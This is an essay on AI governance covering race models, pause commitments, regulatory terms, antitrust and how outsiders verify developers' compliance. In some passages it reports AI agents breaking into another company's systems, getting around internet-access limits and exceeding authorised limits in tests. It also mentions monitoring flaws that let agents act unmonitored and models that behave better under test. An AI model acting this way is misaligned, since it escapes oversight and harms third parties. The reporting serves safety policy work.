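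The prospect of a shared disaster doesn't always encourage restraint. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan studies two players deciding when to deploy. The severity of a catastrophe doesn't affect their timing, so the worse it would be, the wider the range in which they deploy at an expected loss. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that higher risk favours pacing. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a firm can reduce the danger by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader can do so, at least until its rival catches up. A firm that expects its rival to deploy anyway doesn't reduce the danger by waiting.

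The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also agree about the hazard, but real developers don't. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models several players who care differently about winning and about catastrophe, and who each choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology. In every equilibrium without randomised choices, all the players choose the same restrictions, and the preferences of the most reckless player alone determine which restrictions can last. A regulator should therefore test whether the developer least worried about the danger would comply with a proposed rule. If that firm would race whatever the others do, its rivals' willingness to comply won't sustain the rule.

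### Three developers and a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race in months and probabilities. It covers a takeoff period that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Going faster improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to learn about safety before the most dangerous stages. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them would have earned.

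Gan's central comparison is between the benefit of one more month of delay, measured as a cut in cumulative hazard, and the smallest cut for which a developer will accept that delay. With N developers, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's final value, and a sensitivity κ of the prize to arriving early, a racing developer requires a cut of at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

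With three developers, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 0.083 a month. Under a common rule, which binds every developer at once, the industry accepts a month of delay for a cut of only 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from the prize, which some developer will win however fast the industry moves. The rest arises because each developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds.

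| | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One holds back and two respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | About 20 months for the two | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

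The 20-month figure follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates. When only one developer restrains itself, the reduction in risk is only 27 percent of what the same limit achieves when it binds all three. The 69-month common rule would nearly stop capability research, so the row that limits delay to 12 months is a better guide to what a legislature might pass. Even with the 12-month limit, the common rule reduces risk more than one developer's near-total restraint does.

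Whether rivals slow down when one developer does depends on the size of the prize. In Gan's baseline, the prize is exactly the size at which a small act of restraint has no effect on them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are more optimistic in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. Even a mandate that doesn't bind every company could help one make that commitment.

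In Gan's model, safety rules reduce the risk of catastrophe less if they don't also limit speed. If a rule makes every developer devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the developers respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75 to about 54 percent, but it would fall to 4 percent with the same safety share and a common limit on research. Gan expects no slowdown from the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, because it sets no limit on speed.

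A common rule also gives developers a strong incentive to cheat. At the coordinated pace, each month that a developer secretly gains raises the expected value of its final stake by about 2.75 percent, while its share of the added hazard lowers that value by less than 0.1 percent. Developers in Gan's model choose their research shares only once, so they can't punish a cheat, and Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge would fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that can see each other's progress may keep to a safe pace because each knows that the other would respond to a breach.

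#### Which inputs matter

Gan took the assumed 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing developers devote half of their computing power to research, and set the prize's sensitivity to timing so that the model would produce that result. The model's result of 69 months depends on all of these choices.

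The fit fails for some reasonable inputs. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no sensitivity to timing makes 50 percent research an equilibrium. The fit also fails if a year's pause at the start would leave the risk above about 49 percent, or if more than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from powerful models in use rather than from training new ones. Developers may race even harder in these cases. When Gan keeps the original sensitivity and shortens the takeoff period to 12 months, they put 95 percent of their computing power into research.

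The limit on risk matters most, because Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the model should use a higher figure because it covers only worlds in which a full-speed takeoff happens. That is reasonable, but it means the headline comparison assumes a fairly pessimistic view of AI. At a risk of 25 percent, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the baseline.

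### People in a simulated race

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants who played as companies in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a large prize.

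Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, which could wipe out their winnings if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

Further analysis, not planned in advance, showed that players responded to each other. When a player had just chosen safe development and the two players were level, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often, but the statistical evidence for this was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

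This fits the idea that firms comply more readily when they see their rivals complying. However, the experiment doesn't test the models above, because each player bore only their own risk, so one player's recklessness could not ruin the other. It also had no regulator and no binding rule. The setback did resemble a penalty, since it took away the gains of some players who had cut corners. Raising the risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference, which is a slight reason not to rely on ever larger fines.

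### What developers did in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so," as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Both men were describing the middle range, in which a firm would slow down only if the others did.

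In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy along those lines. Earlier versions, starting in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models became more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that pledge, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy keeps some protections whatever rivals do and makes stronger ones depend on rivals adopting them too. The July version still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

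Commentators disagree about how much the policy changed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter replied to a similar argument by saying that the policy had clearly been presented as unconditional. Williams and Freund also point out that the old version gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a danger level, because doing so would trigger burdensome protections or a pause. A mandate that relies on a developer's own test results would create the same incentive, with legal penalties added.

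Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some work in the summer of 2026 without waiting for their rivals. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing further work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised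 limits in internal tests.

These pauses are weak evidence that the developers see a hazard above the upper cutoff, where a firm slows down even if its rivals don't. A two-week delay sets a leading developer back only about 0.6 points on the Epoch index, too little to tell the regimes apart. After a public incident, a firm also faces lawsuits, investigations and lost customers that its rivals don't. It may pause to avoid these even if it would keep racing despite a danger that it shared with its rivals.

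A developer can shelve a release without slowing down. If it keeps improving the unreleased model, its rivals can see less of its progress, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a longer lag before rivals see progress makes pacing harder to sustain. A long pause in development that continued while a rival released a stronger model would be better evidence that a developer is willing to slow down alone.

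### What a mandate must supply in each regime

The table uses the earlier example, with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0. It compares what a firm that starts level with its rival earns in three cases: both follow a rule that keeps them on the safety threshold, both race, or the firm cheats forever undetected while its rival obeys. The figures follow from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, assuming a constant hazard beyond the threshold.

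| Effective hazard | Both follow the rule | Both race | Firm cheats unseen while its rival obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 |

At a hazard of 0.3, both firms are better off without the rule, so they will both oppose it. The rule may still be justified, because the firms ignore the public's losses, but the government has to supply the entire incentive to comply. A firm that expects never to be caught gains 39 percent by cheating. Knowing that its rival complies doesn't make the firm more willing to comply, because cheating is more profitable when the rival follows the rule.

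A firm facing a hazard of 0.9 wants the rule but would still cheat if nobody could detect it. Cheating would gain it only about 4 percent, so a modest penalty with a good chance of detection would cancel the gain. The firm mostly needs assurance that the rule binds its rivals, that everyone starts on the same day, and that someone will notice a breach quickly.

At a hazard of 1.2, a firm obeys even when nobody is watching, and a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival raced. The mandate then matters mainly for firms that believe the hazard is lower. If A puts the hazard at 1.2 and B puts it at 0.3, B will race whatever A does, and the regulator has to enforce the rule against B as though the hazard were 0.3. Independent evidence about the risk could raise B's estimate and so reduce the enforcement needed.

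A regulator can learn something about how much danger each developer sees by offering it a binding limit that takes effect only if its main rivals accept the same one. A firm that sees little danger will refuse or demand something in return. A firm that sees moderate danger should sign and welcome inspections, since it has to worry about its rivals cheating. A firm that signs but resists inspection may be protecting legitimate secrets or planning to cheat.

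## Writing terms that give the disadvantaged firm a reason to accept

In the two-firm example, firm B refuses any rule that cuts its share of future profits from 50 percent to below about 42 percent, and the proposed rule would cut it to 35 percent. Someone drafting the rule can make it acceptable to B by delaying B less, delaying A more, or paying B for what it loses.

To compare these options, suppose that the rule delays A by three weeks and B by ten, and that each week of delay relative to A lowers B's share by the same amount. The seven-week difference then lowers B's share by 15 points, or just over two points a week, so B can accept a relative delay of about three and a half weeks.

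### Delays, deadlines and payments

The simplest change is to make both firms wait ten weeks, even if they finish their tests sooner, which keeps B's share at 50 percent. A waits an extra seven weeks, which adds no safety unless A uses the time for more testing, and both firms lose ten weeks to any developer outside the rule. If that developer took more than about 16 of the 100 in future profits as a result, A and B would both prefer no rule.

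Speeding up B's tests costs less. If A lent B some of its testers and B's delay fell to six weeks, B's share would be 43.6 percent. But A's testers would see B's unreleased models, so B might prefer help from a public testing team.

A deadline for the reviewer also limits B's delay. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) discusses a proposed framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute notes that such a requirement has force only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up. In the example, a six-week deadline would also give B 43.6 percent, but more danger would remain because some models would be released before their reviews were finished. If this raised the chance of disaster from 5 percent to 8, B's minimum share would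 rise to 43.5 percent, so B would only just accept, and at 9 percent it would refuse.

Fixed costs need a different remedy, such as a levy on revenue. In the earlier example, the same $20 million a year came to 4 percent of revenue for the smaller company and 0.1 percent for the larger one. A levy of 0.2 percent on both companies' revenue would cover both companies' costs. But it would do little about delays caused by a shortage of skilled testers.

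The law can also make A pay B. B has no reason to trust a stronger A's promise to pay later, but it can rely on money the government collects before the delay begins. Reserving a market for firms that comply is a less precise way to compensate B, because it also rewards A. With a 35 percent share, B would accept only if the reserved market raised the two firms' total profits by about 20 percent.

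| Terms | Chance of disaster | B's share | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 5% | 35% | 61.75 | 33.25 |
| Both firms wait ten weeks | 5% | 50% | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| B gets help with testing and waits six weeks | 5% | 43.6% | 53.6 | 41.4 |
| Six-week deadline, with some reviews unfinished | 8% | 43.6% | 51.9 | 40.1 |
| Original rule, but the law transfers 10 of A's profits to B | 5% | 45% after the transfer | 52.25 | 42.75 |

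Both firms get more than 40 under each of the last four sets of terms, so both should accept any of them. Firm A still does best under the original rule, so it has a reason to lobby for that rule.

### Taking a large shift in small steps

A legislature could also introduce the delay gradually. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied when gradual change can avoid a fight. In his model, two states divide a territory, and in each period one of them proposes a new border. The other accepts it or goes to war, and its chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period. Giving up land therefore makes the next demand harder to resist. Fearon suggests that firms might face the same problem if they bargain over market shares by threatening a price war in which a larger share is an advantage.

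Fearon proved that the weaker state won't fight at the first demand, provided that neither state likes risk for its own sake, the territory is finely divisible, and power changes smoothly with territory. The state making demands takes just little enough each time that the other prefers to give way.

In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and the demand in each period is

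c(1 − δ)²

Here c is the other state's cost of war and δ is the value today of one unit received next period. If war costs as much as two periods' income from the whole territory and δ is 0.9, each demand is for 2 percent of the territory. A state that began with half would have nothing left after 25 periods. If territory had no effect on power, the first demand would be for 20 percent and the border would not move again.

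Small steps avoid the war, but they don't make the losing state better off than fighting would. Each demand leaves it indifferent between giving way and fighting, so its total discounted losses are as large as those it would have suffered in the war.

Small steps stop working when a small concession suddenly makes the state that receives it much more powerful, as when it lets an army cross a river. Suppose one state would rather fight than keep the present border, and any border it would accept also gives it such a jump in power. If the other state cares enough about the future, it will fight at once. The same can happen when the territory consists of indivisible pieces. Powell later showed that this kind of bargaining closely resembles preventive war.

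The long-run result depends on how much a small gain adds to a state's power. If it adds little, the border settles near an even division, but if it adds a lot, the state that starts ahead eventually takes almost everything. Either outcome could occur in AI development, since followers can copy leaders cheaply, but a leader's models may help it build better ones.

### When capability moves within weeks

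The losing state gives way partly because its largest losses are far off and count for little today. A firm in a fast AI race faces its losses much sooner, so discounting reduces them less. B loses 6.75 under the original rule. If the entire loss came 18 months later, it would still be worth about 5.9 today at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. Spreading the delay over 18 months would change B's answer only if B would lose almost as much by fighting the rule as by accepting it.

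A lag can also grow in importance after the firm has accepted it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, again models an 18-month takeoff, in which progress accelerates because AI helps with the research. By Gan's formulas, a developer seven weeks behind trails by about 3 percent of the whole capability range at month six and 35 percent at month 18. An early delay that looks like a thin slice can therefore become more like the river crossing, without any further demand on B.

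The terms must also change faster than a rival can exploit its advantage. Fearon notes that the time between rounds of bargaining includes the time a state needs to turn new territory into military strength. A developer may be able to use a better model within weeks, while a legislature may revisit a law once a year. In September 2026, the gap between the two leading developers equaled only about seven weeks of progress on the Epoch index.

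Fearon's result therefore applies only partly to AI. If a law phases in unequal delays, it needs a way to correct them without waiting for the legislature. The regulator could track how many days each developer has waited and give priority to reviewing the models of whichever firm has waited longer. If B's relative delay still reached three weeks, A would have to wait too until the difference shrank. With the numbers above, that would keep B above its minimum share.

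If the rule expired on a set date unless the legislature renewed it, B would have another chance to object. But firms might then delay hiring testers or save risky projects until after that date. If only the unequal parts of the rule expired, B would keep most of the protection of a second chance to object, and the safety checks would continue.

### Four limits on frontier development

More demanding limits need the same scrutiny. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four limits that the US government could impose on domestic developers. The project suggests starting with the simplest and choosing between the compute shares and the model lag. The last column lists the firms likely to lose most.

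| Limit | What it requires | Who loses ground |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Developers stop improving frontier models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers | Firms about to overtake a rival, and firms with too few customers to keep their chips busy |
| Minimum compute shares | For example, 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Firms that were using most of their computing power for capability research |
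| Model lag | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Firms whose newest models speed up their research most |
| Risk cap | For example, less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as outside assessors judge it | Firms with the most dangerous models or the weakest safety work |

The same percentage limit on computing power can set one company back more than another, although the AI Futures Project argues that a government couldn't use such limits to punish a company it disliked, since they would apply to all frontier companies equally. Suppose company A has a million chips and uses half of them for capability research, while company B has 400,000 and uses 80 percent of them to try to catch up. B then has 64 percent as much research capacity as A. If the law lets each company use only 5 percent of its chips for capability research,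 A keeps 50,000 and B keeps 20,000, so B has only 40 percent as much capacity as A.

Cutting both firms' research by the same proportion would keep B at 64 percent. But this rule rewards whichever firm was racing hardest when it began, and gives firms that expect it a reason to expand their research first.

The safety share compensates followers because, under the proposal, developers would publish the results and nearly all the code from this work, so a follower could use the leader's safety methods. A company that secretly used the share for capability research would pay for all of that research and give the benefits to its competitors. The project would begin at 5 percent because nobody yet knows how much publication to require. If developers had to publish everything, they might keep their best code out of safety research, making that research less useful. Foreign developers could also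 read the published work.

Developers would also have to stop training on customer data and stop buying AI-generated data from outside, because otherwise they could use the customer share to improve their models. The firms with the most customers would lose the most from this condition.

The model lag has a different advantage. It slows research more when AI would speed research up more, so a developer that doubts AI will soon speed up AI development should expect to lose little. That developer may accept the lag even if it sees little danger. But it could change its mind once its models improve, and it would then have a strong reason to break the rule.

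The risk cap relies on a safety case, a developer's structured argument that its work is safe enough to continue. The leader may have to slow down first if its models are the most dangerous, which lets followers catch up. The leader can regain speed by making its work safer, for example by replacing an efficient training method with a safer one. The AI Futures Project considers a well-run risk cap the best of the four limits, but warns that it depends on assessors' judgments. Companies will pressure the assessors, and a government could use them against a firm it disliked. B can't calculate the effect of a biased assessor as easily as the effect of a 5 percent research share.

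All four limits let developers outside the United States gain ground. The project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. By that estimate, an American regulator could impose roughly a year of delay before China caught up.

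### Promising both a risk ceiling and a deadline

Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep risk below a ceiling and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months. The answer depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, as in the racing model, and sets the ceiling at a hazard of about 4.9 percent a month for the industry, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so it would have to halve nearly six times. That would take at least 17.2 months even if all computing power went to safety research. The takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows another 12, so the regulator has 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can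 meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

If productivity is 69 percent or higher, one plan keeps both. The developer spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the same capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the developer uses the rest for safety. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan doesn't know whether any plan would work.

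Customers lose only 13 percent of the value of five years' service under this plan, but they get no service for the first 30 months. A developer with little cash could hardly accept such terms without outside funding, while one with another profitable business might survive. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, customers lose 4.1 percent over five years under another plan, but they still lose about half of the first two years' value.

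A ceiling on risk also leaves the developer unsure how long the delay will be, while fixed compute shares make the dates predictable but leave the risk uncertain. Gan's ceiling causes a delay of 25 months instead of 12 when safety research is half as productive. Gan models only one developer, but if two firms each faced such a ceiling and B's safety research was half as productive as A's, the same figures suggest that B would fall 13 months further behind. Access to A's safety methods would then be worth far more to B than help with paperwork.

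Compute shares would spare B that uncertainty, but they could make everyone less safe. If safety research achieved nothing, the shares in Gan's scenario would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because developers would spend longer running dangerous models. A lag on research models would raise it by 16.8 points. Gan's results show what a limit could achieve if every developer complied, and they don't account for rivals' reactions.

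### Why firms can't easily write the terms themselves

US antitrust law is an obstacle to A and B agreeing on terms themselves, even though they know their own costs better than any legislature does. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against their harms, but they treat some as illegal *per se*, whatever the reasons for them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a joint pause could fall into this group, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce.

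Safety might not be an adequate defence even if a court weighed the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act itself. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient about AI, where a catastrophe would hurt people who had no part in the deal. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

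The legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. A developer that pauses alone has made no agreement. If each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who orders pauses when a model fails a test, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement between developers but may still count as an agreement. Terms that would reassure B, such as verification and penalties for cheating, also help prove that an agreement exists. If A paid B to delay, that would probably look even worse, because it resembles paying a competitor to stay out of the market.

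Milder forms of help can run into the same worry, and the firms that most need help may be the least able to arrange it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing and shared computing power for safety work among the ways developers could cooperate, and notes that shared computing power would support smaller developers. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often name their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason they don't cooperate more, and start-ups may find the legal review even harder to afford.

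Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, since a company that obeys a binding legal duty isn't conspiring with its competitors. Congress has instead considered letting developers make their own agreements. Representative Latta's June 2026 *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) proposed an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information or help to coordinate a delay, if they first notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission. Either could end the exemption by finding bad faith or unreasonably anticompetitive conduct.

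Senators Schiff and Banks went further in July with the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would expressly protect agreements to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI. Companies would not need approval, but they would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, although the protection for these agreements is the part that would matter most for a joint slowdown.

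An exemption of this kind could protect a cartel. Felstead supports a narrow one but warns that it must not become "cover for ordinary collusion". For example, if A and B were losing money in a price war, they could cite a cybersecurity risk, agree to hold back their next models for six months, and raise prices on the old ones.

The U.S. Senate bill contains some safeguards against this. The companies would have to prove in court that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. The Attorney General could seek an injunction if the agreement broke antitrust law, and the exemption would not protect the companies if the agreement was likely to increase the overall risk. Private parties could still sue over conduct outside the exemption.

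Those safeguards would be hard to use. The notices would be secret, so customers and excluded competitors might never learn what the companies had agreed to. The bill sets no time limit on a delay, and its explicit ban on price-fixing and dividing markets applies only to the clause on sharing information and help. Open price-fixing would still fail the purpose test, but an agreement that raised prices as a side effect would be harder to challenge.

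The bill would let two leading developers share testing software and staff without offering the same help to a third. That could widen their lead over a smaller rival that has to do all its own testing. Congress could instead protect such agreements only if they are open to every frontier developer on the same terms, expire after a few months and come with a public summary. The smaller rival could then get help without having to win the leaders' goodwill.

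## Choosing what to verify and who does the checking

Firm B will accept a delay more readily if it can be sure that firm A is also delaying. A regulator can check a developer's inputs (such as computing power), procedures (such as safety tests) or results (how its models behave). The speed of checking also matters, because rivals can deter a breach only if they would learn of it in time to respond. The last column of the table gives rough estimates of this speed.

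| What to check | How an outsider measures it | What a cheating firm could hide | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: computing power, training runs | Chip inventories, usage logs, power consumption | A run on undeclared chips, or one logged as customer service | Days with continuous metering, a quarter or more with periodic records |
| Procedures: tests done, staff assigned | Documents, interviews, repeating a sample of the tests | Tests run without real effort, safety staff who mostly do other work | Months, or until the next audit |
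| Results: model behaviour | Outside tests, monitoring of models in use | A model that behaves better under test, or a different model from the one in use | Weeks for crude failures, possibly years for deliberate deception |

What a regulator should verify depends on the rule. It can enforce a limit on training only by checking inputs, which are also the easiest to count. But inputs are a poor measure of safety, and they become a worse guide to capability as developers learn to train equally good models with less computing power. The public cares most about results, but a model that does well in a test may still behave badly afterwards. Developers can most easily fake compliance when the regulator checks procedures, because they can run every required test without putting real effort into any of them.

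### Counting computing power

Compute accounting means tracking how a developer uses its computing power, so that an outsider can confirm the declared uses and look for undeclared ones. An auditor establishes how many chips the developer has, collects logs of what they did, and compares the total computing with what the developer declared for training runs, experiments and serving customers. Any unexplained computing might be a hidden run.

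A hidden run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which New York's act starts to apply, would take about 2.9 million chip-days if each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A developer with a million chips would need only 3.2 percent of its capacity over 90 days, and less with faster chips. Idle hardware and failed jobs could easily explain a gap of that size. A run ten times larger would take 32 percent and would be very hard to hide. Compute accounting is therefore better at catching a secret attempt to take the lead than a small breach of a legal threshold.

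A firm could also rent chips through another company or misreport what its own chips are doing. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, is hard to tell from serving customers because much of the computation in both goes to producing text. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe effective compute accounting as technically challenging and expect that less thorough audits will have to take a developer's claims about computing power on trust.

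### Registers and whistleblowers

Registration gives inspectors a list of declared models to start from. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register on which developers would state how much computing power and data went into each frontier model, what tests they ran and what risks they know of. The government would keep this information confidential, as it does with tax returns, and would penalise incomplete or fraudulent entries. Developers wouldn't have to meet any safety standard to register.

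Business customers would have to confirm that a model is registered before buying access to it, much as employers check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. Their computers might repeat the check at each use. A foreign developer that ignored the register would then struggle to sell its model, and the government could quickly stop a dangerous model by suspending its registration. But customers can't check the models a developer keeps for its own research, which is where a secret lead would build up.

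Employees may know about such a model. Suppose 40 people know of a hidden training run and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in any month. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 55 percent a month. If only five people know, the chance falls to about 10 percent, and the run would stay hidden for about ten months on average. As AI agents take over more of the research, a firm may need to tell fewer people. Employees who own shares also lose money if a report slows their firm down, and the loss is largest when the rule threatens the firm's position.

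Brundage and colleagues recommend protected reporting channels, and rewards for employees who reveal undeclared computing power. A large enough reward could outweigh the fall in the value of an employee's shares. Regulators can't rely on receiving a tip by a particular date, but the possibility of one makes every form of concealment riskier.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in how much they can rule out, so Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026, each giving auditors deeper access than the last.

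| Level | Duration | Access the auditor needs | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Some access to models' inner workings, samples of training logs, records of computing power, staff interviews | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
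| 3. High | Several years | All models and training data, safety-related internal messages, and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, hardware inspection, unannounced visits by several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

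At the first level, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. At the third, the auditor could establish that the company had not carried out any undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. The fourth level is meant to satisfy even a hostile government, for example under a treaty between the United States and China.

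Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for every frontier developer and, for now, the second level for the most advanced ones. In January they considered the first level achievable and expected the second to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought the third might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

The two lower levels work best when a company is careless but honest, and a rule that shifts relative capability gives a developer that is losing ground a reason to deceive. Brundage and colleagues suggest higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. Until the third level is ready, a regulator can't safely assume that an audit would expose a determined cheat, so the terms of the rule have to leave that developer with less to gain from cheating.

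Even at the higher levels, the auditor's fee is small next to a frontier developer's revenue. Access and skilled people are harder to obtain.

Audit findings also go out of date. A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions about safety. A training run or a release needs its own review, and automated monitoring has to cover settings that can change overnight. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a certificate should lapse when conditions it depends on, such as the model version, change.

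### Evaluators inside the companies

A permanent outside team can follow such changes as they happen. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI progress and proposed placing independent evaluators inside developers so that outsiders could verify a slowdown. Amodei promised evaluators at Anthropic access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House accord, which includes a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

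The details took longer to settle. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun receiving employee-like access.

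Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the model's neural network. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

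OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the researchers that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

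In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
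- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

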